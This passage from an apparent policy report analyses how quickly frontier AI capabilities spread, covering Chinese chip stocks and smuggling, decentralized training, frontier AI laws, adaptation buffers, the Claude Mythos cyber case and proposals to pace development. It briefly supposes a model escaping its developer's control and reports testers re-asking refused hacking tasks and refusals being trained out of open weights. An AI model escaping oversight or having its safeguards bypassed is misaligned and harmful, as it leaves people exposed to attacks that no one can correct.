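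A run of 10^28 FLOP would take far more chips, though a developer could manage with fewer than the table shows. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek did for much of V3, is up to twice as fast on an H100. The developer could also train for longer, since Epoch AI calculates that runs stop being worthwhile only after about nine months. With both changes, the run would need around 540,000 chips, or half the official Chinese stock.

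But no Chinese developer has half the stock, and every developer also needs chips for customers and experiments. Suppose one company controlled a fifth of the million chips and could spare half of them for 90 days. With those 100,000 chips, it could do a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, somewhat less than was used to train Grok 4. If OpenAI had spared half of the computing power it was using at the end of 2025, it could have done a run almost nine times as large as that company's.

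A shortage of this size delays a follower by months. Take a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, Ho's best guess in section 3, and the follower also triples its chips each year, it reaches the leader's current level in

ln(10) / ln(10 × 3) ≈ 0.7 years

This is about eight months, close to the lag for open-weight models given in section 5. Premise 5 is false because the chips are scarce enough to keep followers behind, but followers still match any particular capability before long.

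### How many copies can run

Chips also limit how much work a model can do once somebody has it. Kimi K3's weights, compressed to half a byte each, need the memory of 18 H100s. A million H100s could hold about 55,000 copies, and 6.1 million could hold about 340,000. Each copy can answer many users at once, but if a country wants AI to do the work of millions of people, a shortage of chips will limit it long before a shortage of models does. The chip shortage already affects everyone to some degree. *The Epoch Brief* of June 2026 reports an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply.

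The H100-equivalent is a poor unit for this comparison because it measures arithmetic, and running a model often depends more on memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies bought almost 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the rules limited their arithmetic speed. But the H20 has high memory bandwidth, and the article describes it as arguably better than an H100 at running models. China is therefore probably at less of a disadvantage in running models than in training them.

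Limiting the number of copies of a model does not stop someone who needs only one. At $2 per chip per hour, a criminal could rent enough chips to run Kimi K3 for $36 an hour.

### Smuggled and rented chips

An obvious reply to all this is that the official figures leave out the chips that matter most. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips smugglers brought into China, working from both ends of the trade:

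- **Diversion.** Indictments and newspaper investigations allege that smugglers diverted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025. The largest case concerns $2.5 billion of servers from the American company Supermicro. Epoch AI discounts the allegations for exaggeration, then scales them up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade.
- **Resale.** Reporters have counted dozens of dealers in China, who sell anything from a few chips to thousands at a time. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by a typical yearly volume and adds something for buyers who don't use dealers.

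The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second gives 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. If the true figure is at the top of the range, smugglers supplied most of China's computing power.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally allowed as of early 2026. The White House's allegation that Moonshot used servers in Thailand concerns the same kind of access. ChinaTalk's estimate includes all the routes:

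| Where the chips come from | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague's separate calculation, based on how much computing power Chinese models need, gave nearly the same total. If that total is right, Chinese developers have access to about an eighth of the world's AI chips, almost three times their official share.

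These estimates seriously weaken the claim that export controls keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands. The smuggled chips alone could train four models the size of Grok 4 at once, if they were all in one place. The estimates do much less to weaken the claim that chips are scarce. The figure of 660,000 is about what xAI had at the time, and even the full 2.8 million is less than two-thirds of what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together were using for their own AI development. Smugglers would have to move millions of chips to close the gap, and Nvidia doesn't service smuggled clusters.

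Rented chips are also easier to control than chips in China, because the owner can turn the customer away. Chinese access to these chips has depended on permission, and ChinaTalk calls for a rule that would make cloud companies identify their customers, partly because the American government doesn't know who is renting what. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs from so far away, but the distance hardly matters, because in a training run the chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the data centre.

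### Chinese production

Smuggling would matter less to China if its own factories could replace Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will sell 5.9 million. Huawei's newest chip also does only half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, and Nvidia's current chips are far faster than the H100. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei's is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

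This is why published figures for Chinese production can look inconsistent. DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship a total of 2.1 million advanced AI chips in 2026, about 13% of the world market by number of chips, regardless of their speed.

Huawei's main problem now is memory. It made many of its earlier chips with processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which it had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects it to use up that stock in 2026. About half of this year's chips use slower memory instead. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

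SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about China, arguing that SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of processors a year for Huawei if it used all of its advanced capacity for them. But those processors would be of little use for AI without memory. As memory production improves, Epoch AI expects the slower processors to become the main limit. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last until at least 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply to it, it would make only about 11% of Nvidia's output. With generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei would produce 4% as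 much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

China's share of the world's computing power can fall while its total grows. Huawei's chips for 2026 would bring the official Chinese stock to around 2 million H100-equivalents, while the world's rises to about 50 million. China's share would fall from just over 5% to about 4%, yet it could do twice as many training runs of any given size as a year earlier. The chip shortage should keep Chinese developers from the largest runs for the rest of the decade, but by then they will have more than enough computing power to train models on the scale of 2025's.

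### Training over the internet

Controlling chips would be much less useful if people could train large models on computers scattered around the world. As Section 2 described, this is difficult because machines training one model must keep exchanging updates, and home connections are slow. Researchers have since found two ways around this problem.

In one approach, every participant holds the whole model, trains it separately for many steps and then sends a compressed summary of what changed. Companies and volunteers used this approach to train a model with 72 billion weights. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that the model performs about as well as some older models of similar size trained in data centres. Anybody could join in principle, but Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* points out that a participant needed eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent.

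In the other approach, each participant holds only a few layers of the model, runs the data through them and passes the result to whoever holds the next layers. This lets people with ordinary graphics cards take part, but they have to exchange data constantly. *Agora* (2026) describes a method that reduces the data exchanged about a hundredfold. Contributors with 330 machines, mostly consumer ones, used it to train Pluralis-8B in 40 days.

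The rule of thumb for training compute gives the size of the runs whose data is public. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* identifies Covenant-72B as the largest successful run of this kind and puts it at about 0.1% of frontier scale, with Grok 4 representing the frontier.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
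| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | about 1.2 trillion, implied by the compute | about 5 × 10^23 |

A newer run, Orion-100B, involves more weights. According to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, it used 48 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in five American data centres and ran at about 65% of the speed of a central cluster. The engineering is impressive, but 48 chips at 40% use would need about six years to train a model of that size on 2 trillion tokens, if the model uses every weight for every token. So Orion-100B is better evidence that the method works than that anyone can train a strong model with it.

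Howard predicted in 2023 that volunteers could defeat limits on compute by pooling their machines, but this has not happened so far. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that decentralized training runs were about a thousand times smaller than Grok 4's. It concluded, according to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 439*, that such runs will probably never match the frontier but could become far larger than they are.

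If all 330 of the machines behind Pluralis-8B contributed for the whole 40 days, each did about 2 × 10^18 operations a day. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would need about 570,000 such machines. Popular online games have more players than that at once. The calculation assumes that the network would be as efficient with a much larger model and over a thousand times as many participants, which is unlikely. Nobody could recruit so many people in secret, either. But it would be unwise to assume that no such network will ever train a model on the scale of those trained in 2025.

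Large companies might also split a training run across their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could connect a dozen data centres thousands of kilometres apart for a 10-gigawatt run, though Epoch AI expects companies to build bigger single sites first. This would not help small actors, who would still need the chips. But a government could divide a run among several ordinary buildings to hide it from inspectors who look only for enormous ones.

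### Whether monitoring has to keep widening

The last counter-argument is that, although chips are scarce now, a regulator could exploit this only by watching more and more people. Kembery (2024) argues in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that oversight based on compute works as long as dangerous models need large, visible clusters, but weakens as small models improve and become easier to hide.

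For any fixed capability, this follows from the fall in required compute described in section 3. If a dangerous model takes 32,000 H100s today, a tenfold yearly fall would cut that to 32 in three years, and a threefold yearly fall would cut it to under 1,200.

Astral Codex Ten argues that the fear of a surveillance state is exaggerated. The blog defends Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China agreement that would require AI chip factories, their customers and data centres to register and submit to inspections. It compares this with the American rules on addictive medicines, which are a nuisance for factories and pharmacies but have not produced a dictatorship. There are fewer chip factories than drug factories, and they belong to bigger companies. The US government has already introduced some rules of this kind. In January 2026, it required chip makers to check customers'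 identities and physical security for sales of certain chips to China.

Some of Astral Codex Ten's readers replied that the comparison works only while AI needs special hardware. They argued that home computers will eventually do what data-centre chips do today, and that manufacturers will design chips that fall just below any legal limit. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could organise secretly. But it partly concedes the readers' point. If production of consumer hardware were heading for twice its current level, Plan A would cap sales or have manufacturers redesign the chips to be bad at training AI. At present growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s. Consumer hardware could matter much sooner if better methods reduce the compute a dangerous model needs, since a tenfold reduction would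 cut the share of devices required to 0.5 to 1%.

Whether monitoring must widen therefore depends on its purpose. A regulator trying to stop anyone from obtaining a particular capability would have to inspect ever smaller clusters and eventually private computers. The job stays about the same size if the regulator watches only the largest training runs, because those need more chips every year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, would be hard to overlook, because according to Epoch AI it holds about 700,000 H100-equivalents, cost about $35 billion and draws over a gigawatt of power.

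### Kennedy's forecast

People have overestimated the spread of a dangerous technology before. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were six by 1975, or seven counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb, and there are nine today.

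Few countries have nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce, which Koonin contrasts with AI's inputs. The basic physics was public, but other governments could refuse to sell a country the parts for a plant to make the material, or insist on inspecting the plant. Many rich countries could have made the material but chose not to, often because they had signed a treaty or had a nuclear-armed ally. Scarcity gave diplomats time to negotiate, and it meant that they had to persuade only a few dozen governments.

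Advanced chips resemble enrichment plants in this respect, and their supply chain is narrower than the uranium industry's. But the number of chips needed for a given capability may fall tenfold every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. Stolen model weights can also be copied and given to thousands of people, none of whom will need the chips that trained the model, whereas someone who steals a warhead still can't make the material for a second.

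## What regulation can do when capabilities spread within months

The chip shortage keeps followers several months behind the leaders, but it doesn't keep them from any particular capability for long. The objection's last step is that rules binding only some developers are therefore futile. This is true of rules meant to keep a capability scarce for good. It is much less obvious for rules that make a company test its model, guard the weights or report an accident, because these can do some good even if every foreign rival ignores them.

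The proliferation objection relies on two assumptions. The first is that developers outside the law are as dangerous as those inside it. This is true when a criminal wants last year's model, because any copy will do. It is false for the newest capabilities, which only a few leading companies have for the first few months. If a new model escapes its developer's control during that time, the developer will be one of those companies, so a law that covers them will cover the model. The second assumption is that the months before capabilities spread are worthless, which depends on how people use them.

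### Which measures need the spread to stop

| Measure | Does it have to stop the spread? | What it achieves if followers are four to seven months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent cap on training, or licences for a select few | Yes, everywhere and indefinitely | A few months' delay, unless the followers' governments join in |
| Required safeguards against misuse | Yes, for determined attackers | Protection until an equally capable open model appears |
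| Security for model weights | Only until followers catch up | Stops a thief from cutting the lag to zero |
| Testing before release | No | Early warning of what anyone will soon be able to download |
| Disclosure and incident reports | No | Governments and other developers learn of failures while few people have the model |
| Liability | No | Developers within reach of a court have a reason to be careful |
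| Rules on use | No | Law-abiding users must follow them whichever model they choose |

The objection is strongest against a permanent cap. If Congress froze American developers at today's level of capability, followers would reach that level in about half a year, and the most capable models could then come from developers the cap didn't bind. Koonin's warning about treaties that restrain only the countries that comply with them applies fully here.

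Licences are harder to classify. A regulator that grants very few, to keep the number of developers small, has the same problem as one that imposes a cap. But a regulator could also license any company that has decent security and reports its test results honestly, which would not depend on keeping the technology scarce.

The proliferation objection doesn't rule out guarding model weights, even though that is a form of non-proliferation, because each model's weights only need to stay secure for a few months. By the time an open model catches up, the company has a newer model to guard.

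Testing is more useful when other developers are close behind. A government that learned in April what a new closed model could do could reasonably expect a downloadable equivalent between August and November. AISI describes the lag in hacking skills as time for defenders to prepare, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences.

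Safeguards lose their value much sooner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety organisation SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. In July UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either. DeepSeek V4-Pro did refuse some of AISI's tasks, mostly ones that required working out how a program functions from its compiled code, so the testers asked again. Someone who has the weights can also train the refusals away. A law that requires American companies to block dangerous requests still makes sense because it stops casual misuse and forces serious attackers onto older models, but it can't do more than that.

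Liability is the weakest measure against foreign followers, because a victim in Ohio would struggle to collect from a company in Beijing. Rules on use are similarly hard to enforce against criminals. But hardly anyone owns the 18 H100 chips needed to run Kimi K3, so most people who want to use it have to rent hardware or buy access from a company that hosts it. Regulators can usually reach those companies, even when they can't reach the developer.

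### Regulating companies instead of models

A law aimed at frontier AI has to define whom it covers, and a definition based on the model goes out of date as training gets cheaper. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore proposes regulating large developers instead of large models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critics said that this would eventually include many ordinary models as computing got cheaper, so legislators added the condition that the training compute cost at least $100 million. The bill could also miss capable models. In the month of the veto, OpenAI previewed o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly below the threshold, though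 it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

They also argue that training compute is getting harder to define. Developers generate training data with other models, and a law has to specify whether that compute counts. When a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, some of the work could be counted twice. If models start to learn continuously while people use them, it may be impossible to say when training ends. A regulator could settle each of these questions, but different states might settle them differently, and companies would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

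Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the law to any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing. American regulators already treat banks and insurers this way, because their products change too fast for rules about each one. Such a law would cover five to ten companies in the United States. It could also deal with risks that have little to do with any one model's properties, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or leaking a secret training method.

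This fits the evidence on proliferation fairly well. The leading companies are nearly the same as in mid-2025, even though the number of models above any fixed threshold has grown. But a law like this regulates only the frontier. It deliberately leaves out small developers, including any that reach a dangerous capability a year after the leaders at a fraction of the cost.

### Whom the current laws cover

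Existing laws mostly combine the two approaches. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, whatever the developer's size, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold, 10^26 operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

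| Law | In force | Main duties | How it treats a Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Tests, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Covers it if the developer offers it in the EU. Open release removes some paperwork, but not the duties for systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | Main duties apply only if the developer passes both the compute and revenue tests |
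| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Exempts developers with revenue below $500 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Similar, plus independent audits | Probably exempts smaller developers too |

None of these laws exempts a company for being Chinese, but the revenue test excludes some of the most important followers. CAISI reports that Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in June, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. That has doubled every year since 2022. If it keeps doubling, it will pass $500 million after

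log₂(500 / 105) ≈ 2.3 years

so Z.ai wouldn't meet New York's test until its 2028 accounts. Investors valued the company at $65 billion in July, which suggests that revenue is a poor measure of a developer's importance. A spending test like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose might catch such companies sooner. Alibaba, by contrast, has far more than $500 million in revenue, but outsiders don't know whether any of its models took 10^26 operations to train.

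On paper, the EU's law has the widest reach. A company anywhere in the world that puts a large enough model on the European market has to comply, and the Commission can fine the company or order it to withdraw the model. Withdrawal is much less effective for an open model than for a closed one, because people who have already downloaded the weights keep them. Efficient training can also put a capable model below the law's compute threshold, as it did with DeepSeek-V3, and the Commission would then have to designate the model individually.

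The American laws mainly regulate American companies. The European law claims authority over developers everywhere, but it can't recall a model file once it has been released. This gap is tolerable for tests, security and incident reports, because the leading developers are mostly American and these duties apply before others catch up. It would be serious if the laws were meant to keep dangerous models away from criminals.

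### Using the delay to prepare

If a capability will spread anyway, governments can use the time before it does to make it less dangerous. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI may soon make terrible attacks easier, but thinks that trying to deny people access indefinitely would be oppressive and ineffective.

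Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that even the real nuclear regime has required a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation.

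Governments could instead help power and water companies strengthen their computer systems, use the newest AI in defensive software before attackers have it, and plan for recovery from a large attack. To defend against biological weapons, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Many of these measures don't require AI. Toner, who isn't an expert in either field, offers them only as illustrations.

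A rough formula shows when a buffer is long enough:

months exposed = months needed to prepare − months of warning before the capability exists − capability lag

People are not exposed if a defence is in place before open models gain a dangerous capability. Suppose the defence takes nine months to put in place and open models are six months behind the first model with that capability. Without warning, people are exposed for three months. If good tests and forecasts had revealed the danger two months before the first model had the capability, the exposure would fall to one month. If the defence means replacing old industrial equipment and takes five years, a six-month lag still leaves four and a half years of exposure.

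Toner would extend the buffer by starting it earlier, through better forecasting, and ending it later, through modest delays to open release. Toner thought the buffer had already started for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI's own tests suggested its models were close to being able to do so. Toner disagrees with many advocates of non-proliferation less than it seems, because when pressed they often turn out to want a delay of a year or two, even though their public arguments sound like a case for permanent control.

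*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) presents a slightly older and broader form of the idea. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. It argues that controlling who develops AI becomes less practical as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

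In June 2026 Kapoor made a similar case, with more emphasis on giving defenders access to the best models. If restrictions gain a few months at most, Kapoor wants defenders to spend them using those models as widely as possible. An American lead over China doesn't help a hospital with insecure software unless somebody uses the leading models to find and fix the flaws. Kapoor also warned that one round of fixes won't be enough, because a model people have already downloaded can become more dangerous as its supporting software improves.

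The more people a company counts as defenders, the harder it is to keep the model from attackers. Preparation may also fail. Toner admits that several new threats could arrive together, or that the owners of vital systems could be very slow to change. The argument also doesn't cover the risk that AI systems escape human control. People have a lot of experience adapting to dangerous tools but none adapting to machines more capable than themselves, and Toner is much less hopeful about the latter.

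### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release, so that they could secure their own software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in free use.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines whether the model justified this treatment. It distinguishes finding a software flaw from building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. On about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good, and that nothing terrible had happened after GPT-5.5's public release. Epoch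 AI traced part of the confusion to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded among 21 major organisations was about 2.4 times the 2025 average in April and 3.6 times in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that leading models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, got only one minor flaw and four false alarms from a newer AI model. Their lead developer saw no sign that it found more than earlier AI tools had.

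Much of the rise may therefore have come from the sudden increase in spending on the search, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models could have found many of the same flaws. Paying defenders to search doesn't require restricting a model. The restriction still gave defenders a head start against the exploits that Mythos Preview was unusually good at building.

#### How long the head start lasted

The general public got access to a model of the same class without waiting for an open one. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The government's order interrupted access a few days later, and public access resumed on 1 July.

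An open-weight model has matched Mythos-class hacking on at least one set of tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, available to download by the end of September, came close, and Barry put it six to seven months behind the leaders. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model did about as well as Mythos 5 in three new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Mythos 5 is Anthropic's June successor to Mythos Preview and is only modestly better at hacking.

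Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 148 days (about 4.9 months) after the release of Mythos 5 and 211 days (about 6.9 months) after Glasswing's partners received Mythos Preview on 7 April. Both intervals fall within the range of four to seven months that AISI estimated in July.

Some defenders had a longer head start than others. Anthropic's chosen partners had almost seven months before an open model matched the one they were using. A small company that first got a comparable model in July had about four months, and its version had safeguards that could interfere with legitimate security work. Kapoor's call for broad access is in effect a call to close this gap.

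#### Whether people used the time

Defenders found many flaws, but in late October emergency fixes were still arriving for some of the world's most widely used software. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes the wave of critical disclosures that people called "Black October", which included flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites, and in GitLab, a software-development platform. Security researchers had reported the PHP flaws after audits with OpenAI's and Google's models. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

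Lambert took reports of strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, and expected the rise in newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. That seems fair, though it also means that seven months wasn't enough for defenders to finish their work. The number of discovered flaws is a poor measure of safety, because it rises when defenders search harder, and a flaw stays dangerous until the people who run the software install the fix. The number and cost of successful attacks would be a better measure, but those depend on many things besides which models attackers can get.

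Meanwhile, the leading models have improved. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed attempt. The network has stronger security than the one that Mythos Preview first completed in April, and AISI hadn't deliberately planted a way in. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by October, so the next buffer has already begun. If the lag stays the same, anyone will be able to download a model with similar skills in the first half of 2027.

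### The debate over banning Chinese models

Some officials in Washington wanted to restrict the followers' models directly. On 20 July 2026, a few days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Axios reported that the Trump administration was again looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese AI. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the options, all of which stopped short of a complete ban:

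- **The Entity List.** The Commerce Department had considered in 2025 whether to add several Chinese AI laboratories to this list of restricted foreign organisations. Americans would then effectively need a government licence to use the laboratories' technology.
- **Procurement.** The government could restrict the use of Chinese models through its own purchasing rules.
- **Warnings.** Officials could publicly describe the models as a security risk, and leave companies to draw their own conclusions.

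The obvious objection to a ban on Chinese models is that nobody can police downloads. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, reported that open weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce, and that critics expected a ban to stifle innovation and encourage monopolies. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte per weight, so it fits on a portable drive. Anyone can also train a Chinese model a little further and publish it under a new name, so users may not know where it came from.

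How much this matters depends on what the ban is for. If the government is worried that American companies will come to rely on Chinese software, or that a model contains hidden flaws, it mostly needs large companies and public agencies to comply. They usually will, because they have lawyers and auditors, so procurement rules could work quite well. If the worry is that criminals will use Kimi K3 to attack American networks, a ban is close to useless, because criminals can ignore it and many of them live in other countries. It could even do harm by taking cheap models away from defenders, who value running models privately on their own machines.

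The debate also came late. Feng reported in July that Chinese open-weight models were already gaining users outside China. A ban only in the United States would not change which models those users run.

No outright ban appears to have followed by early December, but in November the administration issued rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips and servers. KSL's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* describes the rules as the latest attempt to limit China's ability to train its best models on American hardware. Remote access is a more promising target than downloads because a cloud company can refuse a customer. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers have access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them rented abroad. If the rules cover all the rented chips and companies enforce them, they could remove more than a third of the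 total. The rules cannot restrict models that Chinese developers have already published.

### One company's restraint and a rule for all

The leading companies can also choose to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay the main text-prediction stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

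The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

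The waiting period has a larger effect. If a company observed a 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI speeds up AI research, the group expects that AI able to fully automate that research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would delay the same milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively, on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. All these estimated delays are medians of very wide ranges.

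The two-to-three-day figure is small mainly because of what Anthropic chose to delay, so it does not prove that one company's restraint is worthless. The 14-day wait is nominally shorter but achieves several times as much, because it slows the process by which each model helps to build the next.

Competition sets a separate limit. Suppose the leader delays a capability by d months, and the closest developer that hasn't agreed to wait is L months behind. If that developer carries on as before, the date on which anyone first reaches the capability moves by at most

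delay ≤ the smaller of d and L

For Anthropic acting alone, L is only weeks, because OpenAI and Google are close to it. A long pause by one of these companies would therefore mostly change which of them reached a given capability first. If a rule binds every American developer, L becomes the lag of the best Chinese developers, perhaps six to eight months. The limit would be somewhat higher if followers slowed down when they had less to imitate, as section 6 suggested they might.

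In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole frontier together.

Promises also need enforcement. Amodei had compared the research organisation METR's independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in "Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?", replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that nobody should rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. Amodei's November proposals partly address this criticism. They include compulsory tests, outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, and a government power to block dangerous models, all of which Lifland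 supports.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about China. Amodei calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, which is the rival-state version of the proliferation objection. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. A domestic rule can give developers time to use that lead for safety work, but it can't make the lead last for years. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and seek an agreement with Beijing during the pause. If the negotiations failed, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.
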